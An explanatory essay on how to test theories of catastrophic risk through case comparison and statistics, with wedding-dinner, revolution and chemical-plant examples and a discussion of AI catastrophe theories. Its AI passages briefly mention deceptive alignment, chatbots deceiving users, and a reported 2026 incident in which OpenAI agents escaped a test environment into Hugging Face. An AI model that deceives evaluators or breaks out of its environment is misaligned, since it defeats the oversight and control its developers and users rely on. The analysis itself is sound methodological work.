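# Comparing Cases and Counting Them: How to Test Theories of Catastrophic Risk

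## What would count as a test of a theory of catastrophic risk?

A theory of catastrophic risk is a general account of what causes or would cause very large disasters, and under what conditions. Some concern disasters with a long record, such as industrial explosions and reactor accidents, while others concern disasters that have never happened, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers test both kinds of theory in two main ways. They compare a few events closely and ask which differences between them could explain the outcome, or they measure many events and use statistics to judge whether a pattern is stronger than chance alone would produce.

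Both methods need events to study, and no AI catastrophe has yet occurred. Much of the writing on the subject concerns existential risk. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Kasirzadeh (2024) defines this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Data from an extinction would come too late for anyone to use, and Kasirzadeh notes that numerical estimates of existential risks rely on data that are scarce for anything unprecedented.

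Researchers can therefore test a theory of AI catastrophe only through what it implies about smaller events. If very capable AI systems would pursue goals that their makers did not intend, then perhaps weaker systems already do so in minor ways, and someone can go and look. The step from the large event to the small one needs an extra assumption, namely that weak systems resemble strong ones in the respect that matters. When the small event fails to appear, a defender can drop the assumption and keep the theory. When it does appear, a critic can accept it and deny that it tells us anything about stronger systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bring a complaint of this kind against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: they find little evidence in it for the claim in the title, and no way to show the claim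 false. (The three run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer.)

### The basic terms

Suppose some of the guests fall ill after a wedding dinner and the caterer wants to know why. The dinner is a *case*, meaning one event, organisation or country that a researcher studies as an instance of something a theory covers. The caterer remembers another dinner that week with the same cooks and the same menu, but without the oysters, and nobody fell ill after it. A caterer who compares the two dinners and suspects the oysters is using *case comparison*, which means inferring causes from the similarities and differences among a few closely studied cases, without a formal statistical test.

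If one guest had brought a stomach virus to the wedding, that would also have made several people ill. The virus is a *rival explanation*, another explanation that would account for the same evidence. Comparing the two dinners doesn't rule it out, because the guest with the virus would have attended only one of them.

So the caterer telephones all 200 guests. Of the 100 who ate oysters, 30 fell ill, compared with 10 of the 100 who did not. If oysters made no difference, a gap that wide would occur by chance at fewer than one in a thousand dinners. This calculation is a *statistical test*, which measures how well observations on many cases fit a theory, allowing for chance.

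The caterer could do the test only because he had also called the healthy guests. He needed their answers to find the *denominator*, the number of occasions on which an event could have happened, which turns a count into a rate. If he had called only the 40 people who were ill, he would have learned that 30 of them had eaten oysters, but not whether that share was unusually high. If 150 of the 200 guests had eaten oysters, 30 in 40 is the share we would expect if the oysters were harmless.

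### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and causes that raise a probability

A cause is necessary if the effect never occurs without it, as fire never occurs without fuel. It is sufficient if the effect always follows when it is present. The oysters were neither, since ten guests fell ill without eating them and seventy ate them and stayed well. But the oysters seem to have raised the probability of illness from 10% to 30%. Most causes that interest social scientists and safety engineers also make an effect more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it.

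The distinction determines what evidence could refute a claim. A single case can refute the claim that a cause is necessary, if the effect occurred without it, or that it is sufficient, if the cause was present and the effect did not follow. No single case can refute the claim that something raises a probability. To test that claim, the researcher needs rates, which require a count of all the relevant cases, including those in which the effect did not occur.

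Writers on catastrophe do not always say whether they mean that a cause is sufficient for catastrophe or only makes it more likely. Read literally, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, means that building a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability, is sufficient to kill everyone. A single case in which somebody built such a system and people survived would refute this claim, but nobody can look for one without risking extinction. The weaker claim that building a superintelligence makes extinction more probable is easier to believe but would be even harder to refute by observation.

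### Bayes' rule in odds form

Short of a refutation, evidence makes one theory more credible relative to another. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the shift, and it is easiest to use with odds. If the odds of rain are 1 to 4, rain is a quarter as probable as no rain, so its probability is one in five, or 20%. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if one explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. For theories A and B and evidence E, writing P(A | E) for the probability of A given E:

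P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

This follows from dividing the ordinary form of the rule for A, P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E), by the same form for B. The overall probability of seeing the evidence, P(E), cancels, so nobody has to compute it, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) describes as an advantage of using odds.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) works through a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4 after a positive result. The probability that the patient is sick rises from 20% to 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

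A negative result is evidence too. The test misses 10% of the sick and clears 70% of the healthy, a ratio of 1 to 7, so a negative result lowers the odds of illness to 1 to 28, or a little over 3%. Likewise, a theory that makes an event probable loses credibility when the event does not occur, to the extent that its rival made the event less probable.

Now suppose that the test also came back positive for 90% of the healthy. The ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the probability stays at 20%. Evidence that is equally likely under both theories changes nothing, even if it is alarming. If a theory of doom and its rival predict the same events right up to the catastrophe, those events cannot support either one, so a run of quiet years does not show that the people who were unworried were right.

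It also follows that the weight of a piece of evidence depends on which two theories are being compared. A chatbot that deceives its users counts against the view that machines would never do so, but counts little against the view that they would and that engineers will deal with it.

The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a disease affects 0.5% of people, and a test detects 99% of the sick but gives a false alarm for 2% of the healthy. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50, which is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds of disease only to about 1 to 4. Similarly, two people who start with very different odds of AI catastrophe can agree on how strong the evidence from an incident is and still disagree afterwards about the odds.

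Two difficulties arise in applying this method to catastrophes. The first is that people have to supply the numbers by judgement. In the clinic, the numbers come from counting. The 1 to 4 describes an actual population, and the likelihoods come from testing people whose illness was already established. There is no population of civilisations with advanced AI to provide prior odds, and there is usually no trial to provide likelihoods, so applying the rule shows only whether people's conclusions fit their own judgements. The second difficulty is that converting odds of 3 to 4 into a probability of 43% assumes that exactly one of the two hypotheses is true. That holds for a patient, who is either sick or not, but two theories about an AI incident can both be true or both be false.

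### The theories that AI incidents bear on

An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though databases differ on the exact boundary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the main kinds of danger. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, nobody intends harm and the system follows its design or instructions, but these failed to capture what people wanted. In an accident, the system does not work as designed.

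The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the theory of **misaligned goal pursuit** its best-known form, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with Yudkowsky and Soares, shares the concern. According to Kasirzadeh, the theory usually rests on two theses. One is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable system need not have humane aims. The other is that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Bostrom's example is a system told to make paperclips that takes over the resources people need to live, because they are useful for making paperclips. At a small scale, the theory predicts systems that follow the letter of an instruction but not its purpose, or that get around limits on what they may do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform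 Hugging Face, an attack that Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* classifies as misaligned goal pursuit.

**Accidents in complex organisations.** These theories attribute the danger mainly to how people, procedures and machines are arranged, and less to the system's goals. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies are so complicated that even faultless management could not prevent serious accidents, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies his idea to the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also blames the organisation, but in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* she argues that basic engineering practice would have prevented the attack. If Khlaaf is right, careful laboratories should have few such incidents,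 whereas care would help less if Perrow is right.

The **human misuse** theory holds that catastrophe comes from people who want to do harm and whom AI makes more capable. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, finds the prospect of attackers deliberately deploying swarms of agents more troubling than what OpenAI's own agents did. The journalist Derek Thompson is pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Replying to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that the risk is real and that attackers need not wait for organisations to slowly adopt new tools. They think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They point out that software that finds security flaws automatically has been freely available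 for years, and that defenders made it one of their main tools.

**AI as an ordinary technology.** This is Narayanan and Kapoor's own position, and it serves mainly as a rival to the misalignment theory. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and institutions keeping control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but further observation could settle the question. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers put the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2% because their measurements were imprecise, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade is different because it reflects how unpredictable events are, so more data would do little to settle it.

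Narayanan and Kapoor also give a testable reason for doubting the paperclip story. They argue that a system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at that stage. They expect failures like that of a boat-racing program that circled the same targets for points and never finished the race, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. Further examples of either kind therefore have a likelihood ratio not far from 1 between their view and the misalignment theory. If a system passed years of undemanding tests and then turned on its operators in an important post, that would favour the misalignment theory, which makes such an event much more probable than their view does. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes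 both the slow spread and the idea that a risk can be given low priority because it is labelled speculative. The second objection seems fair but limited. Not knowing whether a risk is zero is a good reason to investigate it, but is little help in deciding how much to prepare in the meantime.

These theories overlap. For example, an agent might pursue a badly specified goal in a test environment that its developers built carelessly, using a method that a criminal could soon copy. It is better to ask which features of the event one theory made probable and another did not, because there is no good answer to which theory the event as a whole supports.

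### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The theories above differ over what starts the trouble. Kasirzadeh distinguishes hypotheses about how the first trouble leads to catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, existential catastrophe comes as an abrupt, very large event. She quotes Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that together are bad. In her account, this path has one source, a misaligned superintelligence. Its influence reaches nearly every part of the economy and infrastructure, and each gain in computing power makes the next gain easier and human intervention harder.

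On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in particular sectors. These disruptions interact and make society less able to recover from each new one, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and infringed rights have weakened governments and markets so much that an AI-driven cyberattack, which cuts the power on three continents, leads to collapse. Financial markets fall, people who no longer believe official information riot, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

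The two accounts interpret the same incident differently. If a forged video persuades a large part of the electorate that a fair election was stolen, the video is part of the mechanism on the accumulative account. It reduces the public trust that the country would need in a blackout, which makes an eventual collapse slightly more probable. On the decisive account, the video has no effect on how dangerous a future superintelligence would be. It is at most a sign that developers cannot control what their products do or what people do with them, and it matters only if the same weakness would also affect a much more powerful system, which has to be argued separately.

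A quiet record would therefore count much more against the accumulative hypothesis than against the decisive one. If damage were accumulating, a decade with few AI incidents and good institutional recovery from each would be improbable. But some who hold the decisive hypothesis expect deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under evaluation and turns harmful only once it has enough power. They would expect the early years to look much as they would if there were no danger, so the likelihood ratio would be near 1 and a quiet decade would barely change the probability of their hypothesis.

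Incidents can also make a society more resilient, which complicates any test of the accumulative account. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The Foundation for American Innovation says the shock led to a permanent emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, though the wider network of such teams took more than a decade to build. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators afterwards introduced circuit breakers to halt trading. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries within a worsening trend, so neither episode contradicts her. Distinguishing her hypothesis from the ordinary-technology view therefore requires more than a count of incidents. It requires evidence about whether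 the damaged institutions ended up weaker or stronger.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her account. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring and simulation, and she accepts that researchers would still have to validate the models against historical data.

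She doesn't say where the critical thresholds are. Until somebody proposes one, the hypothesis is compatible with any number of incidents and any loss of public trust, however small. For now, the complaint that Barnett and colleagues make about sudden doom could also apply to gradual doom.

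## How does comparing a few cases test a theory, and what must it assume?

When a theory states the conditions for a disaster, a researcher can look for cases that met them and cases that did not. The best-known rules for comparing such cases come from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Two of them, the method of agreement and the method of difference, work by elimination. The researcher lists every possible cause of the event, then crosses off those that do not fit the cases.

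### Agreement and difference

The method of agreement starts from cases in which the event occurred. Suppose that guests fell ill after two of the caterer's dinners.

| Dinner | Oysters | Cream dessert | New cook | Guests ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Retirement party | yes | no | yes | yes |

The caterer rules out the cream dessert because people fell ill at the retirement party, where it wasn't served. He rules out the new cook, who wasn't working at the wedding. Only the oysters were on the menu both times, so they are the cause under Mill's rule, which identifies the cause as the one circumstance that all the cases share.

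To use the method of difference, the caterer needs a dinner that matched the wedding in every respect but one, and after which nobody fell ill.

| Dinner | Oysters | Cream dessert | New cook | Guests ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Anniversary dinner | no | yes | no | no |

Guests ate the cream dessert at both dinners but fell ill only after the wedding, so the caterer rules it out. The new cook worked at neither dinner, so he cannot have caused the illness. The oysters are the only difference between the dinners, so the caterer blames them.

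The retirement party shows that the cream dessert was not necessary for illness, and the anniversary dinner shows that it was not sufficient.

Mill modelled the method of difference on laboratory experiments, in which a chemist can add or remove a substance without changing anything else. Researchers who compare countries cannot change them this way, so they usually apply the method of agreement twice instead, once to the cases with the event and once to the cases without it. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, points out that many researchers who say they are using the method of difference are using this substitute. It is much weaker, because the two groups may differ in ways that nobody has listed.

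Political scientists usually encounter the two methods as research designs. In a "most similar" design, the researcher picks cases that are alike in many respects but had different outcomes, then looks for a condition that differs between them, as in the method of difference. In a "most different" design, the researcher picks cases that have little in common except the outcome, then looks for a condition they share, as in the method of agreement. The names are easy to confuse, and Sekhon reverses their pairing with Mill's methods.

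Both designs face what the political scientist Arend Lijphart called the problem of "many variables, small N", where N is the number of cases. As Collier (1993) explains in *The Comparative Method*, there are more rival explanations than cases to tell them apart. In 1971, Lijphart advised researchers to find more cases, choose cases that already match on whatever is not under study, and consider fewer explanations. He still thought small comparisons were weaker than statistics and saw them as a first stage for forming hypotheses to test later on a larger sample.

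Mill was harsher, ridiculing people who argued that something could not have made one country prosper if another had prospered without it. The caterer ruled out the cream dessert by the same reasoning. *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (Kurzman, 2025) reports that few social scientists had heard of Mill's methods in 1970. Within a decade the methods were standard, although Mill had rejected their use on societies. He wanted social scientists to reason more like astronomers, who work out from known laws what should happen and then check it against observation.

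### Skocpol's revolutions

The best-known application is *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol asked why social revolutions occurred in France, Russia and China. She defined a social revolution as a rapid transformation of a country's state and class structure, carried out partly through revolts from below. In her explanation, all three countries had fallen behind their rivals militarily, and their rulers needed money and reforms to catch up. Powerful landlords resisted and the state broke down. Peasants whose villages ran their own affairs could then rise against the landlords.

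The three countries differed in most other ways. For example, industrial workers revolted in Petrograd and Moscow in 1917, but France had no such class in 1789, so the method of agreement rules out workers' revolts as the cause. Military weakness, powerful landlords and independent villages remain possible causes. The method of agreement alone cannot show whether all three mattered, so Skocpol also examined England, Prussia and Japan, which went through political crises without a social revolution. On her account, landlords in Prussia and Japan were too weak to stop officials from imposing reforms, and landlords in England controlled the countryside too firmly for peasants to revolt.

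Skocpol said that she was using both of Mill's methods. Sekhon replies that she was at best using the method of agreement twice, since nobody could rerun eighteenth-century France without its landlords. But readers can also check her explanation against the events within a country, as well as by comparing countries. Her narrative of the Chinese Revolution alone runs to 54 pages, according to the blog post *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* (2014).

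### What the methods assume

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson set out the standard objection in 1991. In *Small N's and big conclusions*, he argued that anyone who uses Mill's methods on a few cases has to assume four things:

- Causes are deterministic, so that the effect always follows when its cause is present.
- Nobody has made an error in measuring the conditions or the outcome.
- The event has only one cause.
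- Causes do not interact, meaning that the effect of one does not depend on whether another is present.

Lieberson thought these assumptions were usually unrealistic for social processes, and he used traffic accidents to show what goes wrong when they don't hold. An invented example with two drivers is enough to show the problem.

| Condition | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk | yes | yes |
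| Ran a red light | yes | yes |
| Speeding | no | no |
| Another car crossing | yes | no |
| Accident | yes | no |

A researcher using the method of difference concludes that the crossing car caused the accident, and rules out the drink and the red light because driver B got home safely despite both. If driver B had instead hit a lamp post with no other car in sight, both drivers would have had an accident, and the researcher would use the method of agreement. The researcher would then rule out the crossing car, because driver B crashed without one, and only the drink and the red light would remain as possible causes. The conclusion reverses even though drink is exactly as dangerous in both versions and only driver B's luck has changed.

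*The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples* (Savolainen, 1994) defended Mill's methods against all four of Lieberson's charges, and the argument has continued since. Some of the replies are better than others.

The political scientist James Mahoney has pointed out that once an event is over, it either happened or did not, so its probability in that one case is one or zero. That is true of driver B, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to let the next drunk driver on the road. Sekhon adds that whether the world is deterministic hardly matters here. Even if every accident follows strictly from its causes, there are so many causes, combined in such complicated ways, that the result will look like chance to an observer who has recorded only five of them.

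A better reply on interaction is that a researcher can treat a combination of conditions as a single condition. Sekhon's example from chemistry shows why this is legitimate. Permanganate ion and oxalic acid together produce carbon dioxide, and neither does so alone, so the cause to enter in the table is the presence of both. Skocpol's explanation is a combination of this kind. But the list of candidates grows very quickly. Five conditions give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible causes if every combination counts, and ten give 1,023. This makes Lijphart's problem of too many explanations and too few cases much worse, and only a theory that picks out a combination in advance can keep the list short.

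The assumption of a single cause is harder to do without. Suppose that bad oysters made people ill at the wedding, and a stomach virus made people ill at the retirement party, where there were no oysters. The caterer would cross off both causes, because each was absent from a dinner where people fell ill. If he had served the same white wine at both dinners, he would wrongly blame the wine. The historian William Sewell made a similar objection to Skocpol. The workers' revolt in Petrograd and Moscow may have been necessary for revolution in Russia, he argued, but the method of agreement discards it because the French Revolution happened without a workers' revolt.

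Sewell also objected that Skocpol treated her revolutions as separate experiments, as if earlier ones had no effect on later ones. The Chinese Communists, for example, learned from what the Bolsheviks had done in Russia. If cases influence one another, a second case that resembles the first adds less evidence than it seems to. Statistical tests have this problem too.

The larger the table, the more likely it is to contain a measurement error. A table of six countries with five conditions and an outcome has 36 entries. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 36 are right is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. Some errors would change the conclusion. For instance, a historian could reasonably record Russia's landlords as politically weak, because the tsar's officials dominated the nobility. Powerful landlords would then no longer be a condition that all three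 revolutions share.

Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, accept that a single wrong value can overturn a theory in this kind of research. They conclude that researchers should try to eliminate error from every case, which is feasible with six countries but not with a hundred. This is sensible, but better archives would not settle the question about Russia's landlords, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much power a class needs for the entry to be "yes".

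Mahoney had earlier described a way to make the entries less crude, which he called ordinal comparison. Researchers rank their cases from low to high on each condition and on the outcome, then check whether the rankings correspond. Ranking Russia's landlords below China's, for example, would distort the facts less than having to call each group "powerful" or "weak". Mahoney distinguished ordinal comparison from yes-or-no comparison and from process tracing, in which the researcher checks whether the steps that a theory predicts occurred in the right order within a case. He found all three in Skocpol's book, and argued that critics who looked only at her yes-or-no comparisons had missed much of her evidence. Researchers who rank their cases must still assume that nothing else important varies along with the condition.

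### Explaining one event and testing a general claim

Mahoney and Terrie's more basic complaint is that the critics misunderstand what comparative historians are trying to do. A statistician usually starts with a cause and asks how much difference it makes on average, while a comparative historian starts with an outcome, such as the French Revolution, and asks what produced it. In their view, a standard that suits one of these questions works poorly for the other.

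In Lieberson's example of two drivers, the crossing car is a good answer for an insurer who wants to know why driver A had an accident and driver B did not. But a government that wants to know whether drink causes accidents can learn almost nothing from comparing the two. The example counts against comparing a few cases only when someone uses the explanation of one accident to answer the general question about drink.

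Mahoney and Terrie also defend limiting a theory to a few countries. Such theories involve particular combinations of conditions, and researchers who add more countries soon reach some where other causes were at work or where words such as "landlord" mean something different. If researchers have studied every country to which the theory applies, there is no wider group for the cases to misrepresent. This partly answers the worry about selection on the outcome, or choosing cases because of their outcome.

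It is a good defence of historians, but it helps little in testing a theory of catastrophic risk, because such a theory is meant to cover disasters that have not happened yet. A theory limited to the cases that suggested it can explain those cases very well and still give no guidance about the next disaster.

This approach is nonetheless common. Mahoney and Terrie examined 107 articles from three leading journals of comparative politics, mostly from 2005. More than half looked for the causes of a particular outcome, and more than half treated causes as necessary or sufficient. Just under half did both, also used process tracing, and had none of the core features of statistical work.

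### How often a harmless factor fits

A condition can match the outcome in every case and still have nothing to do with it. Suppose that a researcher has four cases, and that a harmless factor is as likely to be present as absent in each, like the result of a coin toss. To look like the cause, it has to be present wherever the event occurred and absent wherever it did not. The probability of that is

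(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%.

That may sound reassuring, but nobody considers only one factor. If the researcher considers ten harmless factors that vary independently, the probability that at least one of them matches perfectly is

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

With six cases, as in Skocpol's main comparison, a single harmless factor would match one time in 64, and at least one of ten such factors would match about 15% of the time. Going from four cases to six therefore helps a good deal. Ranking the cases also helps, because if there are no ties, a harmless factor puts four cases in the same order as the outcome only one time in 24.

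The method of agreement is more vulnerable to coincidence, because it compares only cases where the event happened and looks for a factor present in all of them. A factor found in nine countries out of ten would be present in all four cases about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 66%), even if it had no effect.

These figures assume that the researcher listed the factors before looking at the cases. People often read about the cases first and then notice what they have in common, so they may have considered far more than ten factors without counting them. A perfect match is stronger evidence for a theory published before anyone had examined the cases than for one devised to fit them.

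### Conditional probabilities

Testing whether a cause raises the probability of an event requires comparing how often the event occurs when the cause is present with how often it occurs when the cause is absent. These two rates are called conditional probabilities. Sekhon's main argument is that comparing them is the proper test in all but very special circumstances, and that two or three cases give very poor estimates of these probabilities.

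The wedding dinner shows how poor the test is. Of the guests who ate oysters, 30% fell ill, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose the caterer had telephoned only one guest from each group.

| What he would have found | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the oyster eater ill | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% |
| Neither ill | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% |
| Both ill | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% |
| Only the other guest ill | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% |

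Although the oysters tripled the risk of illness, he would have blamed them about a quarter of the time. Most of the time he would have concluded that they were not the cause, because the oyster eater was well, and 7% of the time he would have concluded that avoiding oysters makes people ill.

Even a perfect match is weak evidence for a cause that only raises the probability of an event. Suppose a researcher picks two countries with some condition and two without it, before knowing what happened in any of them, and then finds that the event occurred in both countries with the condition and in neither of the others. If the condition raises the probability of the event from 10% to 30%, this result has a probability of 0.3² × 0.9², or about 7%. If the condition has no effect and the probability is 20% everywhere, the figure is 0.2² × 0.8², or about 3%. The likelihood ratio is a little under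 3. A researcher who assumed that causes are deterministic would have called the result conclusive.

Sekhon applies the point to Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help to cause revolutions. The political scientist Barbara Geddes had found countries that faced serious threats and had no revolution. Sekhon agrees that this refutes the claim if Skocpol meant that a threat is always followed by revolution. But he argues that Geddes's data support the claim if Skocpol meant that threats make revolution more likely. He still faults Skocpol's research design because she did not supply the data needed to compare the rates of revolution with and without foreign threats.

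Even good estimates of the two rates would not directly answer the researcher's question about Russia, which is whether revolution would have been less likely there without the foreign pressure. Countries that face threats may differ in many other ways from countries that do not, just as the northern and southern states of the US differ in far more than any one policy. In an experiment, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody has measured. Neither historians nor statisticians working with historical records can rely on random assignment. Sekhon's argument therefore shows that a few cases are worse than many, but it does not show that many are enough.

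### Why two cases are never quite alike

Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, asks what a researcher would have to assume for a comparison of just two cases to reveal the effect of a cause. He uses a notation common in statistics. Let Y(1,T) be the outcome in case 1 with the cause present, and Y(1,C) the outcome that case 1 would have had without it. The true effect in case 1 is Y(1,T) − Y(1,C), but nobody can observe Y(1,C), because the cause was in fact present. The researcher uses case 2, where the cause was absent, as a stand-in. What the comparison yields is

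Y(1,T) − Y(2,C) = [Y(1,T) − Y(1,C)] + [Y(1,C) − Y(2,C)].

The first bracket is the true effect, and the second is the difference that would have existed between the two cases anyway. Suppose a chemical plant that trains its staff has four accidents in a year, while a plant without the training has ten, a difference of six. If the first plant has newer equipment and would have had five accidents without the training, then the training prevented only one accident, and the equipment accounts for the other five.

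The comparison is right only if the second bracket is zero, and Seawright considers four reasons someone might think it is. First, differences between individuals may average out within each group in a large study, but this can't happen when each group contains only one case. Second, the differences between two cases might cancel out, but they could just as easily add up. Third, the differences might be too small to matter, but a reader will believe this only if they are already convinced that the cause under study is the important one. Fourth, there might be no differences at all, which can be nearly true of two chemical samples but not of two countries.

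Seawright's own example is a pair of conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard. Koch was fairly open about his political views, whereas Menard's came out mainly through journalists and lawsuits. It is hard to tell why, because the men differed in several ways. One possible reason is that Menard owns a chain of home improvement shops and has to fear boycotts, while much of Koch's money came from industries that sell to other industries. But they also differed in family background, friends, philanthropy and where they lived, and nobody knows whether each of those differences made them more or less open. Seawright remarks that billionaires are an unusually uniform group by the standards of social science, so if the method fails for them, it is unlikely to work for countries.

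This argument is persuasive about measuring effects. But a few cases can still refute a claim that a cause is necessary or sufficient, because a counterexample does not have to resemble any other case. This assumes that the cases are recorded correctly and that the claim was meant to cover them.

Seawright thinks researchers should still compare cases, but for other reasons. Comparison helps them clarify their concepts and decide how to measure them. It can show whether a cause that operated in one place can operate elsewhere. When the same cause has different results in two places, the contrast suggests what might strengthen or weaken its effect, which researchers can then test by other methods.

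Skocpol and the sociologist Margaret Somers had already allowed for some of this. In *Uses of comparative history in macrosocial inquiry* (1980), as Collier summarises it, they distinguished testing causal claims from two other aims of comparison. One is to show that a theory makes sense of all the cases, which does not really test it. The other is to show how much the cases differ. They suggested that each kind of work prompts the next. One scholar shows that a new theory fits several cases, others look for the conditions under which it fails, and when their comparisons become careless, specialists point out the differences between cases.

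### Order and pace

The method remains in use despite the criticism. *Rethinking Comparison*, a collection published in 2021, names Skocpol's book among the canonical studies that rest on controlled comparison. Its editors, Erica Simmons and Nicholas Rush Smith, think this one form of comparison is overemphasised. Pepinsky (2022), in *Theory, Comparison, and Design*, describes the collection as a defence of alternatives to controlled comparison.

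Some recent work tries to combine Mill's methods with the study of sequences, because a table of yes-or-no entries records whether things happened but not their order, which sometimes matters. The political scientist Tulia Falleti studied Latin American countries whose governments handed powers to local authorities. Local authorities became more independent of the national government where they received money before elections. Where elections came first, local authorities could not afford to run them properly, and the national government could attach conditions to its help. Both kinds of country would have "yes" under both money and elections, so a researcher using the method of difference would rule out both reforms and find no cause.

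The speed of events can matter in the same way. Between 1987 and 1990, protests in the Soviet Union came so quickly that officials were confused and divided over how to respond. If the same protests had been spread over thirty years, they might not have brought down the state, but the table would look the same.

Both problems are fairly simple to fix by adding a column to the table, if the researcher thinks of it beforehand. Falleti's table needs one for whether the money came before the elections, and a column for the length of a crisis would deal with speed. But the researcher needs a theory to know which order or speed to look for. When several routes lead to the same outcome, as with the oysters and the virus, no extra column can make one cause fit every case.

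In that situation, some methodologists now recommend reversing the usual procedure. The researcher works out in detail how the event happened in one case before choosing others to compare with it. If a very different case went through the same steps, the explanation probably applies more widely. If a similar case reached the same outcome by different steps, the researcher has found another way the outcome can happen, and keeps the first explanation even though it doesn't fit both cases.

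## Can a theory be tested on failures alone?

Researchers who want to explain disasters usually start with disasters, since those are the events that leave inquiries, reports and witnesses behind. Choosing cases this way, called *selection on the outcome*, can mislead them.

Suppose that an industry has 100 chemical plants, and ten of them have had explosions. An investigator reads the files on those ten and finds that managers at nine of them were pushing staff to meet deadlines. This doesn't show that the pressure was a cause, because managers at the other 90 plants may have been pushing just as hard.

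| | Explosion | No explosion | Explosion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline pressure | 9 | 81 | 9 in 90 (10%) |
| No deadline pressure | 1 | 9 | 1 in 10 (10%) |

Here one plant in ten explodes with or without deadline pressure, so the pressure makes no difference. If managers had pushed staff at only 45 of the 90 safe plants, the rates would be 9 in 54 (17%) with pressure and 1 in 46 (2%) without it, and pressure would look very dangerous. If they had pushed staff at all 90, the only plant without pressure would be one that exploded, and pressure would look protective. The ten files would be the same in all three cases, so the investigator cannot tell from them which case is true.

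Selection on the outcome can also hide a real cause. Suppose the caterer visits only the wedding guests who were ill enough to go to hospital. Some ate two oysters and some ate twelve, but all are about equally ill, so he concludes that the number of oysters doesn't matter. He has missed the many guests who ate two oysters and stayed well. The few who ate two and went to hospital probably had weak stomachs.

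### Geddes's re-analyses

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) took three well-known arguments in comparative politics that were based on cases chosen for their outcomes and checked them against a wider range of cases.

Several scholars concluded that controlling labour helps a developing country to grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled workers and unions. Geddes scored developing countries for labour repression from 1 (unions were free and strikes were legal and fairly common) to 4 (the government banned or fully controlled unions, or violence against workers was severe). She then compared the scores with growth in national income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth, which seemed to confirm the theory.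 Across the developing world they accounted for only 7%, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly.

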